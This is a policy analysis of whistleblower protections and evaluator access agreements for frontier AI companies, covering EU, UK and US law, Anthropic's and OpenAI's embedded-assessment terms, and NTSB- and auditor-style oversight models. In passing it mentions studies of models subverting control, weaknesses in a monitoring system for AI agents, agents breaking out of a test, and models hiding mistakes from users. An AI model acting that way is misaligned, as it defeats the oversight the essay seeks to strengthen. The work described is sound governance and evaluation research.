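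Article 15 of the EU directive lets a person go public if she has already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action in time. An authority generally has three months, or six in justified cases. She can skip this step if she has reasonable grounds to believe the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage would be irreversible. She can also skip it if going to the authority would risk retaliation or probably achieve little, perhaps because someone might destroy the evidence.

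OpenAI's policy summarises these conditions for its EU staff but gets one of them wrong. According to the policy, public disclosure may be protected if an employee has reported "internally and/or to a competent authority" without result. Under the directive, an internal report alone is not enough. An employee who told only her manager, waited and then called a journalist could meet the condition as OpenAI summarises it and still have no legal protection, unless one of the other conditions applied.

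In Britain, a worker who goes to the press must reasonably believe that what she says is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in all the circumstances. She must usually also have told her employer or a regulator already, or have good reason to fear punishment or the loss of evidence if she did. The law drops this last requirement if the failure is exceptionally serious. A tribunal judges whether she was reasonable after she has spoken, and can consider whom she told, how serious the danger was and whether she broke a confidence owed to somebody else.

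The fourth request in the "Right to Warn" letter, that companies should not punish employees who go public after official channels fail, is closer to these European rules than to anything in American law. The European conditions make sense where an authority can act quickly and keep a secret, but they fit AI less well when a company plans to release a model in two weeks and the authority has three months to respond. A researcher who wants to warn the public before the release then has to rely on the exception for imminent danger, and decide for herself whether it applies.

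### The pending American bill

Senator Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect people who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security weakness that could let outsiders steal a model, or a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

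Bullock and Arnold consider this last part the most important. They imagine a company whose tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases it with safeguards that employees think anyone could get around, and publicly misdescribes the test results. A prosecutor might find a crime in this after a disaster, but beforehand it is far from certain that the company has broken any law. When Bullock and Arnold wrote, before SB 53 passed, an employee fired for quietly telling the government might have had no remedy. Congress could take the standard for protecting her from existing laws, which already cover federal employees who report substantial and specific dangers and railway workers who report hazardous conditions.

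The main objection to such a law is that a disgruntled employee could use it to hand secrets to a rival. The bill addresses this by limiting who may receive a warning. Legisletter's *S. 1792* lists Congress, the Justice Department and the employee's boss. Disclosures to journalists and campaign groups would get no protection, and Bullock and Arnold think warnings about highly speculative future harm probably wouldn't either. Sayidali and colleagues answer that courts have never required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. Both can be right, since a danger can be specific and still fall well short of a catastrophe. The hard case is a researcher who sees a 2% chance of a very large disaster but can't say exactly how it would happen.

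Accounts of the bill differ on contractors. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) lists current and former independent contractors among the people the bill would protect. Sayidali and colleagues treat contractor coverage as an improvement made in a later version. Even if the bill covers independent contractors, an evaluator who works for a testing firm may not be one, because the firm holds the contract.

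A gag clause could not remove the rights the bill creates, which could not be "waived or altered by any contract, agreement, policy form, or condition of employment". The bill would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration, as Meta did with Wynn-Williams. A worker who won could get her job back with double back pay, but no reward. That may not cover the losses of someone with a lot of equity. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year, is out of work for one year, and loses $2 million in shares that would have vested. She would get $600,000 in double back pay, unless the court also restored the shares or counted them as pay.

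The bill has moved slowly despite little open opposition. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee. Twenty-two groups sent the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, a letter supporting it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress regards as essential. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November.

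A House package could also change whistleblower protection in California. It began as a draft called the Great American AI Act, which included protections of its own. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that the package's sponsors hoped for a floor vote in December, and that one sponsor's office expected it to bring state laws on frontier AI safety under federal control. Employees in California could end up with broader or narrower protection than SB 53 gives them, depending on what Congress replaces it with.

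### A danger that breaks no law

Suppose Priya is a safety researcher at the company whose model Ines tested, and she finds the same way past the model's safeguards against pathogen requests. The company has followed its published safety framework and has said nothing false. It knows about the fault and plans to release the model anyway.

In California, Priya is a covered employee because her job is to assess such risks. A biological weapon is on the statutory list, so she can tell her manager, the Attorney General or a federal authority despite her NDA. She needs reasonable cause to think the fault creates a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. She can't safely tell a journalist, or warn a rival whose model may have the same fault. If she designed the product's menus and had only overheard the result, SB 53 would not cover her. The older statute wouldn't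 help either, because the company has broken no law.

If Priya worked in London, her job title wouldn't matter, but the word "likely" would be a difficulty. The law covers information tending to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered", and British tribunals have read "likely" as more than possible. Priya might think there is only a 5% chance that anyone will use the fault to make a weapon. She could argue that a 5% chance of an epidemic already endangers people, whether or not it happens. That seems a sensible reading, but a tribunal might not agree.

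In Paris, the directive would not cover a danger that broke no law. Such a danger is harder to find there, though, because the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Releasing a model despite a known way to get pathogen advice from it could well breach that duty. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, and Priya needs only reasonable grounds for her belief, so she would not necessarily lose protection over an honest mistake about the law.

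Ines knows the same things but is in a worse legal position because she works for the testing organisation. In California she does the work that defines a covered employee, but the developer doesn't employ her. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have included contractors and unpaid advisers, but the governor vetoed it. Ines can use a state reporting system open to the public, but it takes reports of critical safety incidents, most of which involve harm that has already happened. SB 53 also gives her no defence if the company says she broke her contract.

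If the company were OpenAI, her best argument might be its own policy that "anyone else providing services to OpenAI" is always free to report concerns to an outside authority. But the evaluator contract excerpts OpenAI had published two months earlier required written approval before any disclosure, and a court would have to decide which prevailed. She would be better protected in New York if she worked there as a self-employed contractor, since the state's labour law protects some contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

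In Britain, Ines's own employer could not lawfully punish her for a protected disclosure, and section 43J would void any term in her employment contract that barred her from making one. That section does not obviously apply to the separate contract between her employer and the AI company. The law sometimes treats a person as working for the organisation where she is placed, which could help an embedded evaluator whose terms the company largely sets. In the EU, the directive protects both Ines and her employer, and it counts cancelling a contract early as retaliation. A company that never invited them back would be harder to hold liable.

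The table sets out where each of them could take a warning about this lawful release with legal protection against the AI company.

| Insider | Inside the company | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya, California | Yes | Yes, the Attorney General or a federal authority | No |
| Priya's colleague outside safety work, California | No | No | No |
| Priya, UK | Yes | Yes, if a listed regulator covers the matter | Only if reasonable and usually after another channel |
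| Priya, EU | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | Yes, on the same condition | Only under Article 15 |
| Ines, California | No, only the company's own policy | No, only the company's own policy | No |
| Ines, UK | Doubtful | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Ines, EU | As for Priya | As for Priya | As for Priya |

### Why a void clause still deters

Priya's contract may contain a promise of silence that no court would enforce against her. She may keep that promise anyway. The simplest reason is that she doesn't know it is void, since contracts don't list the statutes that override them. If the contract is confidential, she may hesitate even to show it to a lawyer, though British law and the American trade-secret immunity both protect some disclosures to lawyers.

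The cost of a lawsuit can deter a researcher even if she knows the law and expects to win. Suppose she estimates a 30% chance that the company will sue. Defending herself would cost $200,000, and she would have a 20% chance of losing and paying another $1 million. Her expected cost is 0.3 × ($200,000 + 0.2 × $1,000,000), or $120,000. Now suppose a statute makes the clause plainly void. Her chance of losing falls to 5%, and the chance of a lawsuit also falls to 5% because the company's lawyers know the clause is void. Her expected cost is then $12,500. Bullock and Arnold want a clear federal rule for this reason, even though they think courts might already refuse to enforce such clauses against genuine whistleblowers.

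A clear rule would still leave some doubt, because most of these laws void a clause only in part. Section 43J leaves a ban on criticism intact for everything that is not a protected disclosure. Before Priya speaks, she has to judge whether her belief is reasonable, whether her subject is on the list and whether she has picked a permitted recipient. If she gets one of these wrong, the clause may bind her. A cautious person will leave out things that the law would have let her say.

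Companies have little reason to remove an illegal clause if the only consequence is that courts won't enforce it, because the clause can still frighten staff into silence. Rule 21F-17 and SB 53 are stronger on this point than section 43J because they forbid companies to impose such a clause at all. KBR had to pay a penalty for its wording even though no one could identify a witness it had silenced. The penalty was tiny for a company of KBR's size, but every later witness received the new wording.

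SB 53 also requires frontier developers to tell covered employees about their rights, either through a permanently displayed notice or in writing every year. Priya will get that notice, but Ines and Priya's colleague who designs the menus won't.

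## Access agreements that protect the right to publish

Ines could not count on California law to protect her if an AI company sued her for publishing what she found, so much of her freedom to warn depends on the contract her employer signs before she starts work. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators better contracts, and enough of the resulting terms are public to work out what each company would let her say.

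In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. According to Reuters, he wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman responded on 12 September by promising "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence", although companies could still protect sensitive information.

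Access and editorial freedom are separate promises, and a company can keep one without the other. An evaluator may be free to publish everything she finds, but she won't find much if the company shows her very little. Later that month both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement that lists independent evaluation among its four safety measures but doesn't specify how the evaluations should work.

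### The October negotiations

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. One person said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria and conclusions and decided what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models operate. OpenAI said it would redact confidential information but was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

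OpenAI's reply leaves it considerable control. A company that can remove any confidential sentence doesn't need a veto over the full text if its contract treats nearly everything an evaluator learns as confidential, as the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025 do. Still, the sources were anonymous, and companies often start negotiations by asking for more than they expect to get. The agreements they later signed are better evidence of what they would accept.

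### Anthropic's three tiers

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable for its decisions but can't publish everything that bears on safety. It therefore wants evaluators to see the withheld material and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators keep permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave.

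Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit on this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Reuters reports that Anthropic will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Evaluators on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR, the only evaluator on the top tier, has similar publication rights but sees nearly as much as an employee.

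Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can tell readers what kind of material is missing and whether it thinks the redaction was justified, without revealing the material itself. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic may redact. Reuters described the same three categories as material METR cannot access. Both accounts could be true, since METR might come across such material by accident.

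Architecture is the category most likely to cause trouble. If a new design made a model's reasoning less readable, METR could report that the model had become harder to monitor, but perhaps not why.

The lowest tier has a different weakness. Anthropic decides when the trial period ends, so an evaluator who hopes for promotion has a reason to make her first report mild. A trial period is still reasonable, because a new evaluator might misread a test or publish something that helps a terrorist. Anthropic could reduce the pressure on evaluators by announcing in advance what earns promotion, such as a year without factual errors or leaks.

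### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI had given evaluators much less freedom to publish that summer. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to look for weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring AI agents. They wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

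On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. OpenAI said they would get some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training).

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the fullest of the four projects. Six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to subvert the methods that keep them, or their successors, under control. The team will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens while OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports on its findings.

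Apollo will see only material about agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo may speak only to staff OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. The attestation rule covers what these staff say, so Apollo can publish it only with OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof.

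METR's agreement with OpenAI concerns the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. METR will also assess OpenAI's monitoring if the two agree on a scope.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week project due to start in early December. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. It has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

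Transluce has some useful rights in return. It will report which further access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If it disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it can appeal to the company's executives and then to the committee.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. thezvi thought this looked much like contract work.

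### The gap between the pledge and the pilots

The November agreements don't amount to employee-like access, and Transluce says this about its own agreement. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). According to the same article, if an employee outside the approved group approaches Apollo, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before they discuss anything of substance.

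Korbak, whom OpenAI had dismissed that autumn, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to withdraw quietly. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected to OpenAI's power to decide much of what assessors investigate and to set different terms for each. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but part of the criticism has support from OpenAI, which acknowledges in a footnote that METR's assessment is less expansive than the one METR had proposed.

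The limits might also prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive answer, according to Nightingale researchers cited in EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). This matters most for Apollo's question about internal use. If Apollo examines one model over two agreed weeks and finds no subversion, the result will not show whether any occurred in other weeks.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, its frontier assurances lead, wrote that assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

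The lack of standards is a fair reason to start with pilots, but a weaker one for promising employee-like access in September and delivering something else in November. Anthropic had given METR much broader access a month earlier, when the same standards were missing. Security could justify keeping assessors out of Slack, where people discuss customers and personnel matters, but OpenAI could exclude those subjects and still let them read discussions of safety tests.

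### What evaluators had asked for

In a public letter in September, evaluators called for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation as minimum conditions. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Reuters reported. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. METR also wrote that month that evaluators of unreleased models should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, according to Mother Jones.

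The table compares these demands with four of the arrangements. It leaves out METR's and Goodfire's work at OpenAI, where assessors can generally publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information.

| Demand | METR at Anthropic | SecureBio at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of findings (letter) | Yes, with narrow redactions | No, Anthropic must approve | Yes, with redactions and the attestation rule | Yes for released models, with redactions |
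| Broad access (letter) | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | One chapter of a risk report | Agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models and selected tests |
| Protection from retaliation (letter) | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported, but it can take disputes to a board committee |
| Private staff interviews (METR) | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | None reported | Only with staff OpenAI authorises | OpenAI chooses researchers who can give context |
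| Timely publication (METR) | No approval needed | Must wait for approval | After OpenAI's review | After OpenAI's review, and nothing on internal-only models |
| Openness about limits (METR) | Can describe them and challenge redactions | Needs approval to publish | Can explain redactions and refused attestations | Can report refused access and important redactions |

METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest to the demands. The biggest improvement elsewhere is openness about limits, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". It would have let METR and Redwood tell readers about redactions in the summer.

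A contract can't easily protect an evaluator from the simplest form of retaliation, not being invited back. Transluce and OpenAI, for example, intend to follow their pilot with a longer assessment in early 2027, which would give Transluce access to more models and to information about how test results affect releases. They haven't settled the details, so OpenAI can still withdraw from the longer assessment while Transluce is writing its first report.

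### A skipped test

Suppose Ines is now an embedded evaluator, and an engineer tells her that his team skipped a safety test on a model because the schedule had slipped. The test would have shown whether the model hides its mistakes from users. The company has since released the model, and its public safety report doesn't mention the test.

If Ines has METR's terms at Anthropic, the engineer can speak to her as he would to a colleague. She can then search the company's records for the test and ask the people in charge whether they ran it. A skipped test is a finding about the company's practices, so the company cannot veto it. The finding also falls outside the three reported redaction categories, though the company could remove a lawyer's advice about whether to mention the gap. On the middle tier she would have the same right to publish, but she might not be able to see the records. On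 the lowest tier the company could refuse to approve the finding. The finding might also be outside her subject, as it would be for an evaluator reviewing a chapter on biological weapons.

Under Apollo's terms at OpenAI, what Ines can do depends on whether the company has authorised the engineer to speak to her. If it hasn't, she has to involve OpenAI before he gives her any details, and he may then decide not to give them. If it has, she still can't publish what he told her on his word alone. She can ask OpenAI to attest that the team skipped the test or, if the model and the period are within her scope, look for independent proof in the evaluation results. A missing result isn't conclusive, because the team might have stored it elsewhere or replaced the test with a better one.

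The rule has a sensible purpose, since the engineer could be mistaken. But suppose OpenAI declines to attest, and Ines publishes the refusal. Readers won't know whether the claim was false or true but embarrassing. Say they initially gave it a 70% chance of being true, and they think the company never attests to false claims and attests to only 40% of true ones that embarrass it. After the refusal, their estimate falls to 0.42 / 0.72, or 58%. A company can therefore make an accurate warning look less credible by declining to confirm it.

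A better rule would require the company to answer "true", "false" or "we won't say". If it reliably denied false claims, "we won't say" would suggest that the claim was true. Even then, a company might refuse to answer on principle, as Google at first did when Wyden's office asked about secret British orders. Ines would also need permission to say what the refused attestation was about, because readers would learn almost nothing from "OpenAI declined one attestation".

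Transluce's terms suit this case quite well because Transluce is assessing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. If the model had been released, Transluce could report the gap publicly, subject to redactions, and say so if the redactions affected its conclusions. If the model were internal-only, Transluce could give the finding only to OpenAI and the board committee. If the test belonged to the training run that METR is studying at OpenAI, METR might run a similar test itself on a saved checkpoint. The public would probably learn more from a bad result than from proof that someone had skipped the test. Goodfire would most naturally tell OpenAI's researchers, who may already know.

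In each of these four OpenAI projects, Ines would have learned of the skipped test partly by luck. As thezvi pointed out, none of them is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

The engineer takes a bigger risk than Ines does. California's SB 53 does not list outside evaluators among the people he may safely tell, and the recent dismissals at OpenAI give him reason to be careful. Ines should look for documents before she asks for an attestation, because the company would learn from the request that someone had talked. If she finds proof in the records, she can cite them and leave the conversation out.

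### Terms that would help further

A fixed embargo would give the company time to respond or repair a fault, after which the evaluator could publish. Security researchers often give software makers 90 days. OpenAI's protocols include "responsible disclosure periods", which may serve a similar purpose. But Transluce is also banned from publishing results from internal-only models, so if OpenAI never releases a model, the public may never hear what Transluce found in it.

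Agreements also shouldn't make evaluators wait for a model's release before they can publish. METR has argued since 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and the attack on Hugging Face took place during internal testing. A better term would let an evaluator publish 90 days after she reports a fault to the company. If the fault were still dangerous to describe then, she could publish how serious it is and withhold the method.

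To keep an assessment from being dropped silently, a company need only reveal that the assessment has begun. Anthropic and OpenAI have partly done this by naming their evaluators in advance. Transluce has said when it will start and how long it will stay, so people will notice if no report appears. The medical journal editors who acted against sponsors' vetoes adopted a similar idea in 2004, when they decided to publish only trials that sponsors had registered publicly at the outset. Evaluators could also register their questions. Otherwise a company could finish every assessment it announced but drop the awkward question from each.

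When a company and an evaluator disagree about whether a redacted passage is secret, an outside arbitrator could read it in confidence and decide. At present, METR can tell the public that it objects to one of Anthropic's redactions, but readers can't judge who is right without seeing the passage. Transluce's final appeal is to a committee that is independent of OpenAI's managers but belongs to OpenAI's governing foundation.

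Companies have a strong objection to this, since a mistaken ruling could reveal a secret, and that can't be undone. The arbitrator could give the company the benefit of the doubt on technical details, but require it to prove serious harm before removing a statement that a safeguard had failed or a team had skipped a test. The two sides would also have to choose the arbitrator before any dispute arose and share the cost, because an arbitrator who depended on the company for future cases would have the same problem as the evaluator.

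Evaluators have done more to reduce their financial dependence on AI companies than any other kind of dependence. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI will cover its computing costs. METR announced in August 2026 that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could presumably survive the loss of any one company's help. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. These conditions rule out the most obvious conflicts of interest, but even with all the money it needs, METR couldn't study an unreleased model without an invitation. A shared fund would help most if it also chose the evaluator, so that a company couldn't pick the most agreeable one.

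Evaluators also need some secrecy. If a company can see the questions in a test, it can train its model to answer them well without making the model safer. FrontierMath had this weakness, because OpenAI could see most of the problems. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes ways to prevent this. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, administers its AILuminate test privately and keeps reserve questions so that it can rotate them. Google DeepMind researchers wrote of one arrangement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

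Embedded evaluators will find this harder to arrange. OpenAI will supply the devices and infrastructure that Transluce's staff use on site. In the summer review, researchers from METR and Redwood worked on OpenAI's devices with company escorts. A company could learn what an evaluator suspects from her searches, and perhaps who told her. Security staff may need records of those searches to catch a spy, so a ban on keeping them is unrealistic. The contract could bar the managers and teams under assessment from seeing the records, and let the evaluator run some of her tests through a system that hides the questions.

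### If companies refuse

One objection to strict terms is that companies will reject them. No company has to accept these contracts, and a nonprofit that insists on an arbitrator and a 90-day deadline may get no access and so have nothing to publish. The summer review at OpenAI supports this objection. METR and Redwood accepted poor publication terms and found several vulnerabilities, which they would not have found if they had refused. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, though they had not verified the patches.

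Whether strict publication terms inform the public better than loose ones depends on how often companies accept each and how often evaluators can then publish. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company has a serious fault that an evaluator would find if given access. The company accepts loose terms 90% of the time and strict terms 60% of the time. The evaluator publishes a serious finding in 30% of cases under loose terms and 70% under strict ones. The public then hears of the fault in 27% of cases with loose terms (0.9 × 0.3) and 42% with strict ones (0.6 × 0.7), so strict terms inform the public better in this example.

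But the company might fix the fault without any publicity. If it does so half the time under either set of terms, the chance of a fix or a public warning is 0.9 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.5), or 58.5%, under loose terms and 0.6 × (1 − 0.3 × 0.5), or 51%, under strict terms. By this measure the objection succeeds, unless the company would accept strict terms at least 69% of the time. Strict terms might do better if the prospect of publication made the company more likely to fix the fault.

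Companies may be more willing to accept strict terms than they first seem in negotiations. Anthropic was reportedly still seeking strict editorial control ten days before it announced that METR could publish without approval. METR had worked with the company for over a year, and Anthropic had made a public promise, so an unknown evaluator might not have got the same result. Outside pressure probably helps too. Although thezvi wrote that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* described the company as under political pressure. California sued OpenAI that week, and the company linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord.

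Evaluators would also have more bargaining power if they agreed on minimum terms. A company that dislikes METR's terms can turn to a firm that asks for less, just as drug companies could take their trials to a university without a publication rule. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, that Transluce will use to document the conditions it worked under. If evaluators adopted a common standard and published a list of the companies that had declined it, companies would have more reason to accept. Readers could draw only a limited conclusion from a refusal, since a company might have honest worries about security.

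A sensible minimum would start with letting the evaluator publish the scope, list the access the company refused, mark every redaction and report an early exit. These terms expose no trade secrets, so fear for its intellectual property wouldn't explain a company's refusal to accept them. Arbitration and access to source code do put secrets at risk, so evaluators could reasonably compromise on them in return for better access, provided they tell readers that they did.

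## Access and disclosure required by law

Evaluators have to make concessions because an AI company can refuse them access. If a law gives an inspector the right to enter and return, the company can't shut her out over an unwelcome finding, so she can argue over wording without risking her next visit.

An inspector with a legal right of access may still be unable to tell the public anything. Senator Rockefeller had signed no contract, but he still couldn't discuss the NSA's surveillance with his own staff. A right of access therefore needs to come with a duty to publish. Such a duty also makes silence more informative. If an inspector has until a fixed date to publish a warning about any serious danger she has found, and people trust her to do it, they can take some comfort when the date passes without one.

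### How accident investigators publish

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has legal access and publishes what it finds. It is an independent federal agency that investigates civil aviation accidents and some accidents on roads, railways, pipelines and at sea. An investigation of a major accident usually goes like this:

1. The NTSB opens the investigation without asking the companies involved. Its staff can enter the site, examine wreckage and inspect records, and it can subpoena documents and witnesses.
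2. The investigator in charge invites organisations with relevant expertise, such as the airline and the manufacturer, to join as parties. They send engineers, who work alongside the NTSB's staff. They may not send lawyers or insurers.
3. The parties hand over what they find. They may not release information from the investigation before the NTSB does, unless it agrees, but they can share it with their own staff who need it to fix a safety problem.
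4. The NTSB usually publishes a preliminary report after about a month. Later it opens a public docket, a file that contains its factual reports and much of the evidence.
5. The parties can submit their own conclusions, which also go into the docket. The NTSB's members then vote on the findings and the probable cause, and publish a final report.

Like Ines, the parties promise silence, but the NTSB decides when it ends. Federal law even allows the NTSB to publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, normally after hearing the company's objections.

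In March 2018 a Tesla using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a highway barrier in California, killing the driver. Tesla was a party to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation but published statements that blamed the driver. In April the NTSB removed Tesla as a party, although Tesla said it had decided to withdraw, and continued the investigation without it. In February 2020 the NTSB concluded that Autopilot had steered the car out of its lane towards the barrier and that the driver had failed to react, probably because he was playing a game on his phone. By contrast, a company that left METR's assessment of four AI companies early could keep its name out of the report.

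An NTSB for AI could have investigated the attack on Hugging Face without the limits OpenAI set on dates and questions. OpenAI would have supplied engineers and submitted its own account. It could have argued that passages of the agents' reasoning were trade secrets, but the investigators would have decided.

They would also have needed more than METR got in its six days on site. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months but suggests a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

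The comparison with aviation has two weak points. A plane crash is hard to hide, but a company may be the only one to know that its agents broke out of a test, so investigators would depend on someone reporting it. The NTSB also can't force anyone to follow its recommendations.

### When an auditor must go to the regulator

An auditor can find trouble before an accident happens. Since 1995, section 10A of the US Securities Exchange Act has set out what the auditor of a public company must do if she comes across a probable illegal act:

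1. She works out whether the act probably happened and how it affects the company's accounts.
2. She tells the managers, and makes sure that the board or its audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly trivial.
3. She reports formally to the full board if the effect on the accounts is material, nobody has taken timely and appropriate action, and the failure is serious enough that she expects to resign or depart from her standard audit opinion.
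4. The company then has one business day to notify the SEC and send her a copy of the notice.
5. If she receives no copy in time, she has one more business day to send the SEC her own report. Resigning does not release her from this.

The auditor needs nobody's permission to report, and private parties can't sue her over what the report says. If she leaves, the public company must disclose the change within four business days and describe any recent disagreements with her.

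The SEC normally keeps section 10A reports confidential, so investors may not learn why the auditor was worried. Reports are also rare. The US Government Accountability Office counted about thirty between 1996 and the spring of 2003, a period that includes the frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The low count could mean that boards usually fixed problems to avoid a report, or that auditors avoided reaching conclusions that would have required one.

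Suppose Ines is the legally required auditor of the company that skipped a safety test. Under a rule like section 10A, she would confirm the omission in the records and tell the managers and the board. If they still did not run the test, the company would have one business day to tell the regulator. If it failed to, she would tell the regulator herself, and her NDA could not prevent her from doing so.

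The rule would need two changes for AI. Section 10A applies only to illegal acts, and the fault that Priya found in the pathogen safeguards broke no law, so serious danger would have to trigger the duty as well. The regulator would also need a deadline for publishing the warning, because otherwise the warning could remain unpublished. The regulator could leave out the method if publishing it would be dangerous.

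### Official testers in Britain and the EU

The UK's AI Security Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model, so it could not insist on checking the final safeguards on GPT-5.5.

The European Commission has had such powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, it can demand documents from a company. If the documents don't show whether the company is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to test it. It can ask for access to the model through the company's ordinary interface or by other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

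One advantage of the British arrangement is that companies let the institute test models before release. The AI Act mainly governs models that companies put on the EU market, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could demand access to a model that an American company uses only internally.

The Commission's testers are still bound by confidentiality when the law gives them access. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials, and anyone else involved in applying the act, to protect trade secrets and source code. These duties do not affect the authorities' rights and obligations to spread warnings. The Commission may therefore alert the public to a danger, but the act does not oblige it to publish what an evaluation finds. If Ines were one of its appointed experts and the Commission decided to say nothing, she would again know of a fault she could not freely describe.

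### What the state laws require

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois became the first state to require audits of frontier AI companies by independent private auditors when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. None of California's three relevant laws requires a frontier AI company to hire an auditor.

| Law | Audit required? | Who chooses the auditor | Who receives the audit report | What reaches the public |
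|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | No | Not covered | Not covered | The company's safety framework and transparency reports, and a yearly anonymous summary of incidents |
| SB 813, California | No | The company, if it wants one | Not specified | The state's criteria for approving auditors |
| AB 1405, California | No | The company, if it wants one or another law requires one | The company | A register of auditors |
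| SB 315, Illinois | Yes, every year from 2028 | The company | The company, with a redacted copy for the state | A summary and the redacted report |

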